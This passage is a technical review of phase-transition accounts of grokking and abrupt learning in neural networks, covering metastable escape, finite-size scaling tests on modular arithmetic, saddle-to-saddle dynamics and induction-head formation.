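In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trained linear networks with three weight layers on a task with two directions, after first using strong weight decay to make the networks lose the weaker one. The networks took about 5,500 epochs to escape this state and recover the lost direction, though the time varied across 50 seeds. Networks that started from random weights learned both directions in about 10 epochs. The logarithm of the escape time was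 roughly linear in the batch size divided by the learning rate, as one would expect if training noise pushes the network over a barrier. If escape is equally likely at every moment and takes 5,500 epochs on average, about 30% of runs will have escaped after 2,000 epochs and 97% after 20,000. A researcher who stopped at 2,000 epochs would see two clusters, even though most runs in the larger one would escape with more training.

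It is less clear that the escape leads to the better state, because the paper gives the decay strength as 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a figure caption. For the weaker direction, with $\eta=0.8$, Ladewig and colleagues' formula gives equal loss at a decay strength of 0.295, so learning that direction lowers the total loss only if 0.03 is correct.

One signature of a continuous transition is that fluctuations grow near it, because the bottom of the valley flattens and the same amount of noise moves the system further. In the two-layer network with noise $T$, the variance of $w$ just above the threshold is about $T/2(g-1)$, which doubles each time the distance to the threshold halves. Variation across seeds can also peak at a first-order transition. If half the runs end at 0 and half at 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25 even if each cluster is very narrow. A histogram of the individual runs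 distinguishes one broad cluster from two narrow ones, and the Binder cumulant, a ratio of averages that physicists compare across system sizes, does so more systematically.

The other signature is slowing down. Suppose that $w$ in the two-layer network moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope of the loss. Above the threshold, a small $w$ halves every $0.35/(g-1)$ units of time, which is 3.5 units at $g=1.1$ and 35 at $g=1.01$. At exactly $g=1$ the decay is no longer exponential:

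$$w(t)^2=\frac{w_0^2}{1+4w_0^2t}.$$

Starting from $w_0=1$, the output takes about 25 units of time to fall to 1% and about 2,500 to fall to 0.01%. Runs that all stop at the same time will therefore have some output left at the threshold, and the sharp corner in the theoretical curve will look rounded.

Slow training is also an unreliable sign of a continuous transition, because it occurs at first-order transitions too. *Glassy aspects of melting dynamics* (2010) describes how relaxation at the melting point of a system with short-range interactions can become so slow that metastability is unavoidable in practice. Training the three-layer network slows down even without a barrier. Just above $g\approx0.472$, the nonzero valley has gone, but the loss is still almost flat where it used to be, and a run stays there for a time proportional to $1/\sqrt{g-0.472}$. This closely resembles the slowing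 at a continuous transition, but the output then drops abruptly from 0.25 to zero.

### Jumps in perceptron learning

Physicists found first-order transitions in learning long before the current interest in deep networks. In 1990 Géza Györgyi studied a perceptron, a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum, with weights that can only be +1 or −1. This student learns from random examples that a second perceptron of the same kind, the teacher, has labelled. A simple count shows why its performance jumps. Let $N$ be the number of weights, $\alpha N$ the number of examples, and $R$ the overlap between student and teacher, which is 0 for unrelated weights and 1 for identical ones. A student with overlap $R$ agrees with the teacher on a random example with probability $1-\arccos(R)/\pi$. If there are about $e^{Ns(R)}$ such students, the expected number that fit every example is about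 $e^{N\varphi(R)}$, with

$$\varphi(R)=s(R)+\alpha\ln\!\left(1-\frac{\arccos R}{\pi}\right).$$

At $R=1$ the only student is a copy of the teacher, and $\varphi$ is zero. Slightly below that, $\varphi$ is negative because there are too few near-copies for any to pass the test. At lower $R$ there can be a second peak, from the many students that match the teacher less closely. This peak falls as $\alpha$ grows and drops below zero at $\alpha\approx1.45$, where its overlap is about 0.70. Beyond this point, only the perfect student is left. The exact threshold is lower, at about 1.24 examples per weight, because this count uses an average that rare training sets inflate.

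In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby placed such results in a general theory. They found that with continuous weights and smooth units the error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples, while networks without that smoothness can jump to perfect generalization. Transitions can still occur with smooth units. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* describes a transition with hysteresis in a single unit with a differentiable activation function. This transition disappears once the weight decay is strong enough.

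### Two layers that learn a teacher's features

Rubin and colleagues brought this teacher-student approach to networks with two trainable layers, in which the hidden units have to discover useful features. In the first of their two models, the input is a list of $D$ random numbers, and the target depends only on $z$, the input's component along a fixed teacher direction:

$$y=z+\epsilon\,(z^3-3z).$$

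The target thus has an easy linear part and a harder cubic part, with $\epsilon=-0.3$ in the main experiments. With $m$ for the order parameter, a hidden unit's overlap with the teacher, the negative logarithm of its probability simplifies, at the weight scale they used, to $D$ times

$$\hat S(m)=m^2-\frac{u}{\pi}\,q\,(b-c\,q)^2,\qquad q=\frac{m^2}{1+m^2}.$$

This is a Landau potential. The first term penalizes large weights. The second lowers the potential when the weights align with the teacher, and it depends on $b$ and $c$, the errors that the whole network still makes on the linear and cubic parts. The factor $u$, the combination that stays fixed in their large-size limit, scales this second term. They call $u$ the effective interaction, and it increases with more examples, less noise or a narrower network.

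For $u$ below about 30.2, the deepest valley is at $m=0$. All hidden units fluctuate around zero overlap, but the fluctuations become larger along the teacher direction, which already helps with the linear part. At the critical value, two more valleys near $m=\pm1$ become as deep as the one at $m=0$, and some units move into them. If $b$ and $c$ stayed the same, a further increase in $u"$ would send all the units there. But the units that have moved reduce the network's errors, so the rest benefit less from moving. The valleys therefore stay equally deep over a range of $u$, and only the share of units in each changes. Beyond that range, all units have specialized.

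Rubin and colleagues compare the middle phase to water vapour under compression. Droplets form at a certain pressure, and as the volume shrinks further, more vapour turns into liquid while the pressure stays the same. The specialized units correspond to the droplets, though they have no location in space. A droplet is much denser than the vapour, but the average density in the container changes gradually. Likewise, the overlap of a single unit jumps, but the output of the whole network changes continuously, with a kink where the change begins. The two clusters of a first-order transition appear among the units of one network, and the test error need not be bimodal across seeds.

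To test the theory, they trained 200 networks at each setting. The basic version had 700 hidden units, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples, for which $u=30.2$ corresponds to a noise level of $\sigma^2\approx0.18$. The networks began to learn the cubic part at about that level, and the onset became sharper as the networks grew. A histogram of the overlaps matched the predicted potential before the transition and showed the new valleys after it. The evidence is fairly coarse, since the experiment used only five noise levels, none between 0.15 and 0.2, and the input dimension, which controls the sharpness, varied only from about 53 to 212. By comparison, an infinitely wide network of the conventional kind, whose features do not adapt, would need around 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

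The second model learns addition modulo a prime $P$, with hidden units that square their input. Its order parameter is the strength of a given frequency in a unit's weights, because single-frequency waves are useful features for modular addition. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations numerically for $P=401$ and found that the mixed phase begins when the noise level falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The network's error shrinks by 30% over that range. To make the problem solvable, they added an unusual penalty on the sixth power of the weights and assumed that the network trains on every possible sum, which again rules out late generalization.

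In both models the control variable is the noise level, the number of examples or the width, not training time, because each network trains to equilibrium. The closest link to grokking comes from an additional experiment with only 600 examples. Rubin and colleagues reduced the width from 2,800 to 700, and the narrower networks developed the new valleys. At a width of 700, the test loss dropped sharply after a long delay. This shows that a first-order change in the features and a late drop in test loss can occur in the same network, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The order of any transition behind grokking in ordinary training is unresolved, and Bi and colleagues point out that neither a long delay nor a sharp change implies a particular order.

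## Testing for a transition by changing the system's size

Researchers need evidence that grokking is a transition and not a crossover before they can settle whether it is first-order or continuous. Transitions and crossovers can look equally steep at any one size, so physicists measure the same change at several sizes to see how it varies as the system grows. This method, called finite-size scaling, has a fixed order of steps, and a claimed transition can fail the test at any step.

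### The procedure

The first step is to choose a size variable that enlarges one kind of system and leaves everything else the same. Otherwise, the change may get sharper for an unrelated reason.

The next step is to choose an order parameter other than the score that needs explaining. For example, another plot of test accuracy would not help explain why test accuracy rises steeply.

One then plots the order parameter $m$ against the control variable $f$ at each size $L$ and looks for sharpening. Near a continuous transition at $f_c$, theory predicts

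$$m(f,L)=L^{-\beta/\nu}\,\mathcal F\!\left[(f-f_c)\,L^{1/\nu}\right],$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the same function for every size. The exponent $\nu$ controls how the change narrows, since its width is proportional to $L^{-1/\nu}$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly $m$ shrinks at the threshold itself. If the width stops shrinking, the change is a crossover.

Sharpening is weak evidence by itself, because the steep part may also keep moving as the system grows. The Binder cumulant, which the physicist Kurt Binder introduced in 1981, tests for a fixed location:

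$$U_4=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

The angle brackets are averages over repeated measurements at one size and one setting. In a large magnet with no external field, $U_4$ is close to 0 in the disordered phase, where $m$ follows a bell curve centered on zero, and close to 2/3 in the ordered phase, where $m$ is always near $+m_0$ or $-m_0$. If the scaling formula above holds, the powers of $L$ in front of $\mathcal F$ cancel in the ratio. $U_4$ then has the same value for every size at $f=f_c$, so the curves cross there. If the crossings keep drifting as the sizes increase, or the curves never cross, that is evidence against a transition at a fixed $f_c$. Researchers have also applied this test to learning-rate thresholds.

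The fluctuations come next. The susceptibility of a system with $N$ units is, up to a constant factor,

$$\chi=N\left(\langle m^2\rangle-\langle m\rangle^2\right).$$

Suppose $m$ is the share of units in state B. If all the units change together, $m$ is either 0 or 1, its variance is at most 1/4, and $\chi$ peaks at $N/4$. If the units change independently, the variance is at most $1/(4N)$ and $\chi$ peaks at 1/4 for every $N$. At a continuous transition, the peak grows like $L^{\gamma/\nu}$, where $\gamma$ is another exponent. A peak that levels off as the system grows indicates a crossover.

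The order of the transition is worth testing only after these checks. At a first-order transition, a histogram of $m$ has two peaks, and the probability between them falls toward zero as the system grows. $U_4$ often has a negative minimum as well, but this is weaker evidence because a distribution with only one peak can also have a negative $U_4$. For an exponential distribution, for example, $U_4$ is −1.

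### A test on modular addition

Bi and colleagues applied this procedure to addition modulo a prime $p$, with $p$ as the size. They varied the fraction $f$ of the $p^2$ possible sums used for training and measured each network at the end of its run. Their result therefore concerns a threshold in $f$ across trained networks, not how suddenly a network changes during training.

Their order parameter, the spectral head-tail contrast, describes the network's internal activity on sums it did not train on. They record the activity of the 128 units just before the output and compute the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which show how the variation is divided among 128 independent directions. With $p_j$ as the share of the $j$th largest eigenvalue,

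$$m_{\rm HTC}=\log\frac{p_1+\dots+p_5}{p_6+\dots+p_{128}}.$$

This measure is 0 if the top five directions carry half the variation and 4.6 if they carry 99%. It rises when a network replaces diffuse activity with a few regular patterns.

The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, 10 fractions from 0.15 to 0.80 and 50 seeds, for a total of 6,500 runs. The second covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds. Every network was the same two-layer transformer, trained for up to 40,000 steps.

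| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction where the cumulant curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a growing peak | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Minimum of $U_4$, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The order parameter rose more sharply at larger primes, and the crossings showed no significant drift with size in either sweep. The first location is rough because the nearest fractions tested were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results on the coarse grid, with thresholds of 0.465 and 0.431, compared with 0.411 for addition in the same analysis. Multiplication is a useful check because multiplying nonzero numbers modulo $p$ is equivalent to adding exponents modulo $p-1$, so it should be about as hard for the network as addition. The gap of 0.02 between their thresholds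 is well within the spread.

To test for a crossover, Bi and colleagues fitted the height of the fluctuation peak with a power law in $p$ and with a curve that levels off, $a(1-e^{-bp})$. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes error and extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the AIC difference depends only on their errors. If each prime contributes one peak, an AIC difference of 11.4 means that the levelling curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law, and 16.8 means about 16 times.

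The evidence on the transition's order is mixed. $U_4$ became negative at the two largest primes, 307 and 397, but the value of −0.67 was extrapolated along a straight line in $1/p$ rather than measured. That value would arise if a fifth of the runs had the same high value of $m$ and the rest had zero. The histograms over seeds, however, had a single peak. One of the two tests for bimodality could miss such a lopsided split because it required balanced numbers of runs on both sides of a gap, but the other, a smoothed histogram, should have been able to show it. Bi and colleagues leave the order unresolved, which seems right.

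### Weak points in the design

Bi and colleagues expected a capacity limit at very large primes, but it may already matter at the largest primes they tested. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random answers and found that they could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At $p=397$, the training set is 40% of the sums, or about 63,000 examples, and memorizing their answers takes about 545,000 bits. Bi and colleagues' network has roughly 500,000 parameters at that prime, so by this estimate it can store about 390,000 bits. Memorizing the training set would take about 2% of the network's capacity at $p=53$, 84% at $p=307$ and 139% at $p=397$. These figures are approximate because the estimate comes from a somewhat different transformer. Still, $U_4$ turns negative only at the two primes where memorizing the training set becomes hard or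 impossible, so the negative values could be a sign of limited capacity instead of a first-order transition.

Song and Ye also found that grokking becomes rarer as the prime grows. They trained networks of many widths on half of all modular divisions, with ten seeds each. At primes of 193, 197 and 199, no width they tried produced delayed generalization in all ten seeds.

The number of passes through the training set also changes with $p$. A run of 40,000 steps with 512 examples per step processes about 20 million examples. At a training fraction of 0.4, that is more than 10,000 passes for $p=53$ and about 325 for $p=397$.

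The measure of fluctuations also has a problem. Bi and colleagues define $\chi$ as the variance of $m$ across seeds multiplied by the number of seeds, always 50. They argue that this factor does not affect whether the peak grows or levels off. That is true of a constant factor but not of the usual factor $N$, which grows with the system. Without $N$, the two-state system above has a peak of the same height at every size, so a textbook first-order transition would look like a crossover. The variance they measured grew anyway, quite unlike the variance of a system of independent units. But their order parameter $m$ is a logarithm with no practical ceiling here. If the difference in $m$ between memorizing and generalizing networks increases with $p$, the variance will increase even if the switch between them stays gradual.

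The levelling curve is also a weak alternative to test against. Its height can at most double when $p$ doubles, so it fits badly whenever the peak grows faster than $p$ over the range tested, even if the peak would stop growing at larger primes. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this simple alternative.

The cumulant depends on where the order parameter has its zero. Equal numbers of runs at 0 and 1 give $U_4=0.33$, while equal numbers at 1 and 2 give 0.55, even though the spread is the same. Symmetry fixes the zero for a magnet, but here the zero depends on the choice to count five eigenvalues. Counting three led to the same conclusion, whereas counting ten weakened the separation at large sizes. Subtracting the mean before computing the cumulant would remove this dependence.

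All 50 seeds at a given prime and fraction share one training set, so the fluctuations reflect the initial weights and the course of training, but not the choice of training sums.

### Does the critical fraction stay put?

Earlier experiments found thresholds in the same region. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113 grokked when trained on 30 to 50% of the sums and generalized immediately when trained on 60% or more. Those trained on 10 or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

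That last result may depend on when training stopped, as Power and colleagues' threshold does. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained simpler networks without attention in 384 configurations and found that the time to generalize was roughly proportional to the training fraction raised to the power −2.04. If that relation holds, doubling the number of steps would lower the threshold by about 29%, for example from 0.42 to 0.30. Bi and colleagues' crossing would be more convincing if it didn't move when the runs were twice as long.

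Results conflict more directly on how the threshold depends on $p$. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that the critical fraction falls as the modulus grows. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives a rate for this fall in two-layer networks. In the theory, each hidden unit climbs towards a peak of an energy function, and some peaks correspond to features that generalize. For addition modulo $M$, a random sample of order $M\log M$ sums is enough to preserve those peaks. This is a fraction of order $(\log M)/M$ of all $M^2$ sums, and the thresholds in Tian's experiments followed that curve.

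Between $p=149$ and $p=397$, Tian's law would lower a threshold of 0.42 to about 0.19, but Bi and colleagues' crossings in that range differ by only about 0.02. If the law held for their transformers, no fixed critical fraction would exist in the limit, and the number of examples divided by $M\log M$ would be a better control variable. The discrepancy may come from the architecture, or tighter capacity and fewer passes through the data may raise the threshold at large primes and hide the predicted fall. A sweep that increases width and training time with $p$ could distinguish these explanations.

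The learning rate also matters. With 20% of the sums modulo 127 as training data, Tian found that learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to the general solution, while 0.005 led to one that did not generalize.

### Gradient avalanches

Two other attempts from 2026 use different sizes and order parameters. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) borrows a model of earthquakes. It links a network's parameters at random in a graph and marks the 10% with the largest gradients as active. Each active parameter passes some of its gradient to its neighbours, which may then become active too. The size of the resulting avalanche is the total number of activations. The size of the largest avalanche grows as $N^D$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the order parameter. Random gradients give $D\approx1$, which is unsurprising because a tenth of the parameters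 start active at any network size.

$D$ rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters learned XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is on). XOR has only four examples and the networks trained on all of them, so this is abrupt learning and not grokking. The companion paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), studied transformers that grokked addition modulo 59, and there $D$ fell from 1.12 to 0.92. Wang interprets these opposite changes as attraction towards a shared critical state at $D=1$.

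A simpler reading is that the gradients are organized differently before and after learning, and any quantity that moves from one side of 1 to the other has to pass through it. The paper includes useful controls. In runs that never grokked, $D$ stayed above 1, and a second prime gave the same downward crossing. But another control, which removed the avalanches' influence on training, changed $D$ by up to 0.14 near the transition. That is larger than the gap between 1 and either 1.12 or 0.92.

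The larger difficulty is that $D$ is a slope fitted across all the sizes together, so it has no value for a single network. One therefore cannot check whether $D$ changes more sharply in larger networks or whether its cumulant curves cross.

### A renormalization-group account

Chen, Wang and colleagues apply the renormalization group to a two-layer network in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026). The method merges neighbouring units, but hidden units have no natural neighbours, so the researchers place the network's 500 units on a line, with strongly interacting units close together. They then merge adjacent pairs and fit a 2 by 2 matrix that describes how merging changes two average interaction strengths. The matrix's eigenvalues, 1.57 and −1.62, yield five critical exponents. The order parameter is the sum of the squared weights, and the control variables are the training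 epoch and the weight decay.

The exponents agree with direct fits to training runs within 10%, but this is weaker evidence than five independent matches would be. The two eigenvalues are almost equal in size because the diagonal entries of the matrix nearly cancel, and setting both sizes to 1.59 still gives exponents within about 12% of all five direct values. The matrix also rests on little data, since about 97% of the weight in the fit falls on five of the 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay.

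Chen and colleagues also vary the modulus, which they treat as the system's size. Across seven moduli, the spread in when runs generalized shrank relative to the average wait as the modulus grew, and the accuracy curves roughly coincided after rescaling. But they centred each modulus's curve on its own average transition time, so the curves had to meet there. The rise in accuracy can also narrow relative to the wait in a system with one variable. The variance of the order parameter peaks at epoch 118, while they place the transition at epoch 145, where test accuracy rises fastest. At an ordinary critical point, these two times would converge as the system grows, but they do not test whether this happens.

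### Whether the three claims are compatible

| Study | Control variable | Size | Order parameter | Type of transition claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Training fraction | Prime $p$ | Concentration of internal activity | Order unresolved |
| Wang | Training time relative to grokking | Parameter count | Exponent $D$ of the largest avalanche | Critical, type left open |
| Chen and colleagues | Epoch and weight decay | Modulus $p$ | Sum of squared weights | Scaling of a continuous transition |

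The three claims concern different changes, so they can all be true, but the studies do not confirm one another. A threshold in the final state as the training fraction varies does not imply a critical moment during training, or vice versa. The studies are also not direct evidence for or against Rubin and colleagues' first-order transition, which occurs in networks in equilibrium.

Bi and colleagues reject parameter count as a measure of system size, whereas Wang's exponent cannot be defined without it. Bi and colleagues' tests could have produced evidence against a transition, since their comparison could have favoured a peak that levels off and their crossings could have drifted. Neither of the other two studies compares a transition with a crossover, so their exponents describe how certain measurements scale without showing that anything becomes discontinuous.

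## Sudden changes during training

A network needs only two weights to learn suddenly. Suppose its input is 1, its output is the product $ab$ of its weights, and its target is a number $s$. If the loss is $\frac12(ab-s)^2$ and the steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab),$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so two tiny weights barely move. If they start out equal they stay equal, and the output $u=ab$ follows

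$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}.$$

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an argument for studying such simple models first, compare this curve with that of a network with a single weight, which starts improving at once. For $s=1$, the two equations and their three-weight counterpart give these times:

| Weights multiplied | Starting value of each weight | Output reaches 50% at | Rise from 10% to 90% takes | Rise as a share of the wait |
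|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ ($u_0=10^{-6}$) | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | $10^{-6}$ ($u_0=10^{-12}$) | 13.8 | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | $10^{-3}$ | 999 | 2.0 | 0.002 |

The rise takes exactly $\ln 9\approx2.2$ units of time with either one weight or two. The second weight only adds a wait before the rise, and this wait makes the rise look sudden.

The wait occurs because the network starts near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Two weights that start at $w_0$ take a time of about $\ln(1/w_0)$ to move away from the saddle point. With three weights, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, and the wait grows to about $1/w_0$.

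When time is measured in units of the wait, this S-shaped curve also becomes a step as $w_0$ shrinks to zero, so two weights are enough for a true discontinuity. But the curve sharpens so slowly as $w_0$ shrinks that the two weights would have to start at about $10^{-95}$ for the rise to take only 1% of the wait. With three weights, a starting value of 0.005 is small enough.

If a network has several features to learn, its loss can drop this way several times. Suppose a second pair of weights has a target of 0.5 and also starts at $u_0=10^{-6}$. Its output rises at $t=13.1$. The total loss therefore falls from 0.625 to 0.125, stays there for a while, and then falls to zero.

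Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved a general version for networks with one pair of weights per input, including when inputs are correlated. As the initial scale $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the network's position at any fixed time approaches the origin. But if time is divided by $\ln(1/\alpha)$, the path converges to a series of jumps from one saddle point to the next. These jumps can remove features as well as add them. In their example with two inputs, the coefficients go from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2), so the network drops the first input and later uses it again with the opposite sign.

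### Abrupt learning and grokking

These examples are abrupt learning, not grokking, because the training loss itself drops late. The same task can produce both. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, where the input is a string of $n$ bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones among $k$ particular bits is even or odd. With fresh examples at every step, error plateaued for a long time and then fell rapidly. Some networks trained on a small fixed set fitted the training examples first and generalized much later.

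Authors still confuse grokking with abrupt learning. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes four training runs whose loss drifts from about 0.95 to 0.80 and then drops to between 0.16 and 0.18. Once a run leaves the plateau, it reaches a loss of 0.5 within 40 to 50 steps. The paper calls this "grokking-like", but it is abrupt learning because the drop is in the training loss.

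### Hidden progress

A network can change steadily while its loss curve is flat. In the two-weight network with $u_0=10^{-6}$, the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.499 halfway through the plateau. But the logarithm of the output, $\ln u$, has risen at a constant rate since the start and is halfway to its final value, so anyone who recorded it could predict when the loss would drop.

Barak and colleagues looked for something similar in sparse parity. They explain the network's eventual success by a slight difference in the gradient for the relevant bits, which is present from the start and which training gradually amplifies. The largest change in any one weight since initialization grows during the plateau, while the error stays near 50%. Two other results suggest that the network isn't trying solutions at random. A random search is most likely to succeed at the very beginning, but they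 saw no early successes in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network was trained on.

They also proved that the plateau can take up nearly all of the training time. Their idealized network multiplies $k$ sums, each over $m$ inputs, only one of which is relevant. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other $k-1$ relevant weights, so its growth keeps accelerating. It has to reach roughly $\sqrt m$ to stand out from the irrelevant inputs, and by then it is growing so fast that the rest of training takes only a fraction of order $m^{1-k/2}$ of the total time, which is on the order of 1% for $k=4$ and $m=100$. In this network, the drop sharpens as the problem grows, but only relative to the length of the plateau.

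*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* tracks hidden progress in a network that learns addition modulo 113. The trained network represents numbers as rotations and relies on five frequencies. One can therefore calculate the loss using only those frequencies (the restricted loss) or with those frequencies removed (the excluded loss, measured on training data). These two measures divide training into three phases:

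- **Memorization**, up to epoch 1,400: the training loss falls, and the five frequencies play no part.
- **Circuit formation**, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400: the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is coming to depend on the frequencies. The test loss stays flat.
- **Cleanup**, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000: weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution, and the test loss drops.

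The network had therefore mostly learned the general solution before the test loss dropped. But the five frequencies are known only from the finished network, and the paper reports no way to predict when the drop will come. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence that internal measures can give early warning is still retrospective.

The existence of such measures is also not very surprising, because training is made of small steps. Some quantity will usually change gradually, and a researcher who knows the final solution has a good chance of finding it. Interventions are better evidence that the quantity matters. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of a transformer's attention that falls on the tokens needed for each answer. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8, partly during the plateau. Multiplying the attention on those tokens by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it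 by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. Starting with the final attention weights practically eliminated the plateau, whereas starting with the final feed-forward weights did not.

### The formation of induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language model training also involves attention heads, which compute how much information each token should take from each earlier token. The change is the formation of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the current token is "Marie", an induction head attends to the token that followed "Marie" last time and makes "Curie" more likely. This normally takes two heads in different layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first mark each token with the one before it.

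Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. This drop was below 0.15 before 2.5 billion training tokens and about 0.4 after 5 billion. In terms of probability, the models went from giving the correct token at most 1.16 times more probability at the later position to giving it about 1.5 times more. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss had a visible bump there. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the improvement.

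An experiment tested the connection by changing the architecture so that a single head could use information about the previous token directly. With this change, one-layer models also improved, and deeper models improved earlier. The evidence is weaker for large models, which had only 15 checkpoints per run. The window came at about the same point in training for models of many sizes, so there is no sign that the change gets sharper in larger models, although 15 checkpoints are unlikely to reveal such a difference.

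The two-weight network suggests why induction heads form suddenly, because each of the two heads is of little use without the other. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) makes this more precise by reducing a small transformer to two parameters. One sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and the other how strongly the second layer attends to matching tokens. The loss is flat when both are near zero, drops steeply when both are around 1, and is flat again beyond that. The reduction assumes the output weights adjust much faster than these two parameters.

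Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found that two components may not be enough to explain the timing of the drop in loss. Their transformer saw two labelled images and had to label a third that matched one of them. During the plateau it was right half the time, because it had learned to choose between the two labels but not which one was correct. Then accuracy rose to 99.99%. They held parts of the network's activity fixed throughout training and identified three subcircuits that each developed smoothly and together produced the drop. One of them copied the label to the output, which researchers had often assumed was easy. The network also formed several induction heads whose effects added up. Any one of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task alone, but the drop then came later.

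### Effects of the time axis and checkpoints

A logarithmic time axis makes late changes look sudden. A score that rises at a constant rate from 0% at the start to 100% at step 1,000,000 has reached only 10% at step 100,000. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000,000, it therefore stays at or below 10% for the first five-sixths of the width and rises the other 90 percentage points in the last sixth.

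A linear axis can also make early changes look sudden. The window in which induction heads form lasts about as long as the training before it, so the rise is slower, relative to the time that precedes it, than the two-weight network's. But in a run of 250 billion tokens, the window takes up only 1% of the axis, and the rise looks almost vertical.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a transition in the word lengths and vocabulary of a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare, at a point where the loss curve shows nothing unusual. The paper deliberately uses a linear axis, which avoids the problem with logarithmic axes, but its evidence comes from a single model size.

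The time of a sudden change depends on how the change is defined. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) lists three definitions: the point of steepest slope, the first crossing of a threshold, and the first bend in a fitted line with three straight segments. For the two-weight network with $u_0=10^{-6}$, the change comes at time 5.8 with a 10% threshold, 6.9 with the steepest slope, and 8.0 with a 90% threshold.

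Sparse checkpoints are also a problem, because any change that happens entirely between two of them looks instantaneous. Pythia, a family of language models released with many intermediate checkpoints, has one every 1,000 steps for most of training. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so these checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, not much less than the whole window in which induction heads form.

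### Jumps in Pythia models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these checkpoints to study when individual abilities appear. It covers models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the prompt contains a sequence of numbers and then repeats it without the last number, which the model must supply. An ability counts as present once the correct token is the model's most likely next token.

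All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned this task, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size that differed only in random seed learned it at quite different times. If training stops at a fixed step, these differences in timing can look like a threshold in model size.

The change was abrupt even in a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token, which stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a gradual improvement only looks sudden because the test marks answers as right or wrong. The model may still have improved earlier. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand would lower the loss on that token by 6.9 nats but be invisible on a plot of probability. A plot of log probability would show it.

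Different prompts for the same task also had their jumps at different training steps, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after each jump. They ran the later model on the prompt, recorded each head's attention pattern, and inserted the patterns into the earlier model one at a time. They then inserted the 16 patterns that had most raised the correct token's probability all at once, which recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could therefore already use the right information but was not yet attending to it. They found similar results for completing a split word, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

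This is good evidence about individual prompts, though it is somewhat biased upward because the 16 heads were chosen by their effect on the same prompt. For the number task in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads chosen for different prompts had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared heads divided by all heads in either set), compared with 0.05 expected by chance. The mechanism is therefore partly shared across prompts, but the patterns from one prompt might work less well on another.

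They studied the process more closely in a synthetic task with 16 input bits and 16 output bits, where each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits. This amounts to 16 of Barak and colleagues' problems at once. A one-layer transformer learned the task in a series of drops in loss, each of which came from learning one output bit. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads shifted from attending almost uniformly to attending to the three correct inputs for one output bit. When the researchers added a bias towards the correct inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

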